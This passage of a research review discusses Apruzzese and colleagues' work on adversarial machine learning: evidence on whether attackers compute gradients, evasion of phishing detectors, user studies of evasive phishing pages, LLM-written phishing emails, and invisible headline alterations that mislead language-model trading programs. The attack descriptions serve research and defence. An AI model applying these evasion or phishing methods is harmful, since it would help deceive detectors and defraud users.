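The claim in the paper's title rests on an absence of known cases. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searches returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", and Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident that involved gradients. But an attack gets into such a database only if somebody notices and reports it, and the detector misses a successful evasion.

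It is very hard to tell from an evasive page whether its maker used a gradient or guessed well. The authors admit that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The paper ends by remarking that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet", and the talk ends similarly. The authors hope that better forensic methods will help. The title is therefore stronger than the findings, which support the narrower claim that simple tricks often work, so many attackers do not need anything better. That could change if defenders learned to stop those tricks.

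A later survey gives some idea of how often attackers could use gradients. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do with their systems. All six of the commonly studied types of attack were possible against at least some of the systems. However, only 4.1% of the practitioners gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which an attacker needs to compute gradients directly. A larger share, 34.6%, gave outsiders enough access for black-box evasion, in which the attacker can send inputs but doesn't need the model itself.

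Limits on queries narrow the opportunity further. Most published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of practitioners allowed a number in that range, although about 24% allowed more. The top three teams in the phishing contest also used between 100 and 1,000, so many real systems would have cut them off or never answered them. The survey relied on volunteers, many of them recruited through social media, and it measured attackers' opportunity rather than actual attacks. It supports the complaint that researchers assume attackers have too much access, but it also shows that some systems are exposed.

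Attackers without access to a model may still find a similar one. Nearly half of the practitioners adapted third-party models, and an attacker might be able to get the same starting model and calculate gradients on it. Raff and colleagues consider attacks with partial knowledge realistic for similar reasons, but they cite tests in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

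If an attacker does get full knowledge, chaining several models may not help the defender much. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) attacked PhishIntention and DynaPhish, two systems that look for a known brand's logo on a page and check whether the web address belongs to that brand. The systems' neural networks include a defence that makes gradients hard to calculate, and in earlier tests it appeared to stop gradient attacks almost completely. After Roh and colleagues adapted their attacks to this defence, the attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time against individual models. Against the full chain of models, they reduced the share of phishing pages caught to between 3% and 33%.

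Roh and colleagues describe this as evidence that evasion is practical in real deployments. That claim is somewhat too strong, because both targets are research systems that they ran themselves, and their attacker mostly knew the models' internal parameters. The chain also lacked anything like Facebook's checks on accounts and automation. Blurring the screenshots slightly before analysis, which takes little effort, made the attacks less successful. The study is a good reason not to rely on a series of neural networks for protection, but it leaves open whether any phisher has attempted such an attack.

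Evidence from actual incidents has hardly grown. Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks and found that most were academic demonstrations, made little sense for a real attacker, or could have been prevented by ordinary security measures. The clearest exception involved the antivirus product Cylance. Outsiders who could study it on their own computers found a way to make malicious files look harmless, and robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies. But the outsiders disclosed the flaw to the company, and the case is not evidence that criminals used it, let alone that they calculated gradients.

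Other researchers have begun to build the objection into their experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) includes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of following a gradient. Such an attacker still optimises, though less efficiently, so evidence that attackers don't compute gradients doesn't show that they never search systematically.

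In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known intrusion had used gradients, and argued from this that resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit. It included no new search of incidents. The original evidence came from a phishing detector and a general database, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about network intruders, whose successful evasions are even less likely to leave evidence that anyone can inspect.

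## Phishing, human victims and the use of AI by attackers

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) treats phishing detection as a two-step decision, because a phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. Software blocks pages that look fraudulent, and a person judges those it lets through. A researcher who tests only the software can't tell whether the attack would have harmed anyone, so phishing is a good area in which to test Apruzzese's criticisms of attack research.

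Phishing is also cheap, and most attempts fail. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) point out that evading a detector helps only until someone reports the page and it goes onto a blocklist. Other researchers had cracked the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, but they needed more than 24 hours of constant queries. A phisher who weighs costs against returns would probably make more pages rather than spend that long on a filter.

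### Where an attacker can interfere

Suppose a phishing page has a 40-character web address. The detector turns the page into features, including the length of the address, and a model classifies the page from those features. The phisher can move the page to a 20-character address without any access to the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues call this a change in the "website space". Someone who had broken into the detector could make it record a length of 20 for the longer address, which is a change in the "preprocessing space". With deeper access, the attacker could change the number after the detector has checked it for errors, just before it reaches the model. In this "machine-learning space", the attacker could even set the length to zero, which is impossible for a real address.

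The distinction was partly a reply to Fabio Pierazzi, Apruzzese's regular co-author. Pierazzi and others had argued that experiments in which researchers edit features directly are unreliable, because the edited features may not match any page that could exist. Apruzzese and colleagues answer that this doesn't matter if the attacker has write access to the detector's internals, and that their scheme therefore validates the earlier experiments.

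The answer is correct, but it defends those experiments by assuming the attacker has a kind of access that Apruzzese and colleagues themselves consider very unlikely in phishing. The attacker they consider realistic knows some of the features the detector uses, never sees its decisions, and changes only the webpage.

SpacePhish (2022) tested 18 phishing detectors, built from two public datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (the address, the page's content, or both). It ran 12 attacks on each detector, varying the features targeted and the space in which the attacker interfered. Training each detector on 50 random draws of the training data produced 900 models, each tested on 1,200 adversarial examples, according to the project's website.

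The low-effort attacks weakened five of the six detectors that used all the features. On the Xphish dataset, logistic regression, the simplest of the three algorithms, caught 86% of phishing pages without the attacks and 36% with them. The detection rates of the random forest and the neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the Zenodo dataset, logistic regression failed again and the neural network's detection rate fell slightly. The random forest showed no statistically significant change (p = 0.22). Apruzzese and colleagues call it immune, but this result doesn't rule out an effect.

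The abstract gives the damage as 3–10%, which is smaller than in several of these results. The range seems to come from the random forests that used only a page's content, whose performance fell by about 3% on one dataset and 10% on the other.

Attackers who never see a detector's verdict can also make their pages easier to catch. One random forest that used only addresses caught 56% of the original Xphish pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because the changes happened to make the pages look more suspicious. Attacks in the machine-learning space did much more damage and defeated most of the detectors that used all the features, but they require the break-in that few phishers would attempt.

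Ignoring the features that an attacker can change had substantially reduced the detection of botnets. With phishing, the loss depended on the data. On Xphish, a random forest that ignored the address caught only 3% fewer phishing pages than one that used all the features, and changes to the address could not affect it. A forest that ignored the content caught about 50% fewer. On Zenodo, the forest that used only the address did almost as well as the one that used all the features. A defender would have to measure the loss on the pages that its own users encounter.

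Apruzzese opened the conference talk on the paper by asking whether anyone in the audience had ever read about an attack with an effectiveness of 3%. Such a weak attack can still matter when phishers put up many pages. If they put up 10,000 and a detector catches 95% of them, 500 reach users. If changing a few lines of code lowers the detection rate to 92%, 800 reach users, an increase of 60%. Researchers who look only for attacks that break a detector completely would miss such attacks.

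Apruzzese and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept. None of the 18 detectors analyzed an image of the page, unlike the commercial system in the paper on gradients. The researchers also tried easy changes on detectors from an industry contest, and these changes sometimes cut the detectors' confidence by more than half. A drop in confidence is weaker evidence than an evasion, since a detector may still block the page.

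### Whether people notice

Draganovic and colleagues obtained screenshots of real phishing pages from a security company. The company's image-based detector had not classified these pages with enough confidence to block them automatically. The team chose 18 of them, added two genuine pages and recruited 126 people through social media for what they advertised as a "Website Content Perception Survey". They didn't mention phishing because they expected that forewarned participants would be harder to fool. For each screenshot, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it showed a popular brand's webpage.

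The phishing pages got an average rating of about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. A crude imitation of Netflix near the end of the questionnaire got about 3. People with a strong interest in IT were no more suspicious of the first four pages than people who used computers only when necessary, but they became more sceptical later. This may be because they caught on, or because the later pages were worse. The team had put the most convincing pages first, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

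It is hard to estimate from the ratings how many people would fall victim to the pages. Someone might agree that a screenshot shows a popular brand's page because it plainly depicts Instagram, without having considered whether the page is authentic or being willing to log in. The team also selected the pages, and most of those the company supplied were poorly made, so the average rating is weak evidence of how convincing an ordinary evasive page is. Most participants came from German-speaking countries, and nobody was over 65. The study does show that evasive pages vary greatly in how well they fool people, so the team advised the company to start by fixing the errors that let through pages people also believe.

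In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), including Apruzzese, objected to two features of that design. Participants didn't know the study's purpose, which may have made their answers unreliable, and they saw no ordinary phishing pages, so the study couldn't show whether the evasive changes made any difference. The team therefore told its 470 American participants that the new study was about recognising phishing. Half judged seven genuine pages and eight unaltered phishing pages. The other half judged seven genuine pages, four phishing pages that the team had altered and four real phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector.

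The team first trained a random forest that caught 98% of phishing pages. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept only those the random forest missed. The changes were spelling mistakes in the text, a strip of small images at the bottom, a password field that displayed the password, and a new background image.

| Pages shown | Share that participants judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 86–88% |
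| Unaltered phishing | 51% |
| Altered with spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered with images, visible password or background | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |

Participants recognized phishing pages by their spelling mistakes but overlooked changes that covered far more of the screen. Only three of the 89 usable comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background. Many participants who correctly identified an altered page as phishing gave reasons unrelated to the alteration. Another participant was sure that a fake Wells Fargo page was genuine because they had checked their account just before the study.

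That participant fits a wider pattern, in which people who said they visited a brand's website at least sometimes had about 16% lower odds of judging its pages correctly. Draganovic and colleagues had likewise found that people who knew a brand rated its fake pages slightly higher (4.14) than people who did not (3.96). Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. Both effects are small, but notable for appearing in such different studies.

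The result for the real evasive pages is harder to interpret. People recognised them more often than unaltered phishing pages, but the evasive tricks may not be the reason. The team had no original versions of these pages without the tricks, the pages covered only eight of the fifteen brands, and criminals may have made them less carefully than the pages in the comparison group. The laboratory pages give better evidence about the effect of the changes themselves.

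A noticeable change to a phishing page can still help an attacker. An unaltered page got past the team's detector about 2% of the time and then fooled about half of the participants, so it would have fooled roughly 1% of people overall. If spelling mistakes always got a page past the detector, it would fool 15%. If a new background worked on the detector only four times in ten, the page would still fool about 20%. Comparing the two changes by the detector's errors alone would therefore wrongly rank the spelling mistakes as more effective than the background.

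This calculation counts a wrong answer about a screenshot as a stolen password. The participants had no email that led them to the page, no address bar to check and nothing to lose. They were also looking for phishing, so people busy with something else would probably do worse.

### Emails written by machines

Sending phishing emails to employees who don't expect them removes some of these problems. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) sent more than 71,000 simulated phishing emails in three organisations, from smaller businesses to a multinational. One type of email had a button to click. Another was nearly identical but replaced the button with a QR code, a method known as "quishing". They created a third type using a large language model and publicly available information about the target.

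The QR code drew people to the landing page about as often as the button did. A detector that reads links in an email's text may miss an address inside an image, so an attacker who switches to QR codes may evade detection more often without fooling fewer people. Yuan and colleagues had looked for the same combination in altered websites.

In one company, more than 30% of the opened emails written with the language model led to a visit to the phishing page. Such emails can therefore work very well, but the figure excludes unopened emails, and visitors did not necessarily enter a password. The emails also drew on background research about the target, so the result applies to the whole method rather than to the model alone. A person with the same information might have written an equally good email.

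Tests of phishing email detectors are flawed, much as tests of intrusion detectors are. In *E-PhishGEN*, Pajola, Apruzzese and others argued that the standard collections of phishing emails are out of date and mostly in English. They rebuilt a range of published detectors and found that most were almost perfect when trained and tested on the same collection. Such scores leave later researchers almost nothing to improve, even though phishing emails still reach people's inboxes.

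The team then used a language model to generate a new collection of emails in three languages, which avoids the privacy problem of publishing real ones. The same detectors did much worse on this collection. The poor scores could partly reflect the way a language model writes, so they don't directly measure how many real phishing emails the detectors would miss. But they do show that a near-perfect score on an old collection doesn't reliably predict performance on other emails.

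### AI as a target and as a tool

Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) wrote *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, because people often confuse offensive AI with adversarial AI. Offensive AI means attacking with AI, such as using a language model to write a phishing email, while adversarial AI means attacking an AI system, such as altering a phishing page to fool a detector.

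Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI can overlap, since an AI-driven attack may target another AI. In Apruzzese's early research, the Modena group attacked AI without using it when they lengthened a botnet's flows by fixed amounts, and later used AI to attack AI with their reinforcement-learning program. The difference affects the choice of defence. Making a model resist altered inputs can help a detector that misreads network traffic, but it does not protect an employee who receives a persuasive email, for whom staff training is more relevant.

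Schröer was also the first author of the much larger *SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI*. (An SoK, or "systematisation of knowledge", is a paper that organises what a field already knows.) For this study, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 95 research papers, 38 briefings from security-industry events such as Black Hat, answers from 549 survey respondents and the opinions of 12 experts. They applied the same criteria to all of these so that they could compare, for example, a laboratory demonstration with a member of the public's worry about the same kind of attack. They considered harm to people as well as to computer systems.

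The study's mix of sources makes up for some gaps in academic work, which may overlook things that practitioners or ordinary users have noticed. But these sources can't show how common the attacks are, because research papers and conference briefings usually demonstrate that something is possible, and surveys record what people believe or fear. Twelve experts are also too few to represent the views of the profession. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what attackers could do with AI than for estimating what they are doing. Apruzzese had faced the same lack of evidence when asking whether attackers compute gradients.

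### Headlines that mislead a trading program

Apruzzese's work on finance, which grew out of the Liechtenstein-funded project SAMLAF, again treats AI as the target. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Advije Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov studied trading programs that use a language model to judge whether news about a company is good or bad. Their attacker has no access to the trading program and can only alter headlines about a stock on a single day. The alterations are invisible to a human reader but change the model's input, so it fails to recognise the company or misjudges the tone of the news.

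The team built a trading program that combined these judgements with price forecasts, and simulated its trades on 14 months of real market data. One day of altered headlines lowered the simulated annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. A firm that limits the size of its trades or has staff review them might lose much less. To check whether the scenario was plausible, the team examined common tools for collecting news and surveyed 27 practitioners in financial technology.

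Few of the papers that Apruzzese had reviewed for the work on gradients measured anything in money, but here a firm can compare the financial damage with the price of a defence. People also play a different role in this attack than in phishing. A phishing page has to persuade the person who sees it, while an altered headline only has to avoid making a reader suspicious, and a fully automated system may have no reader at all.
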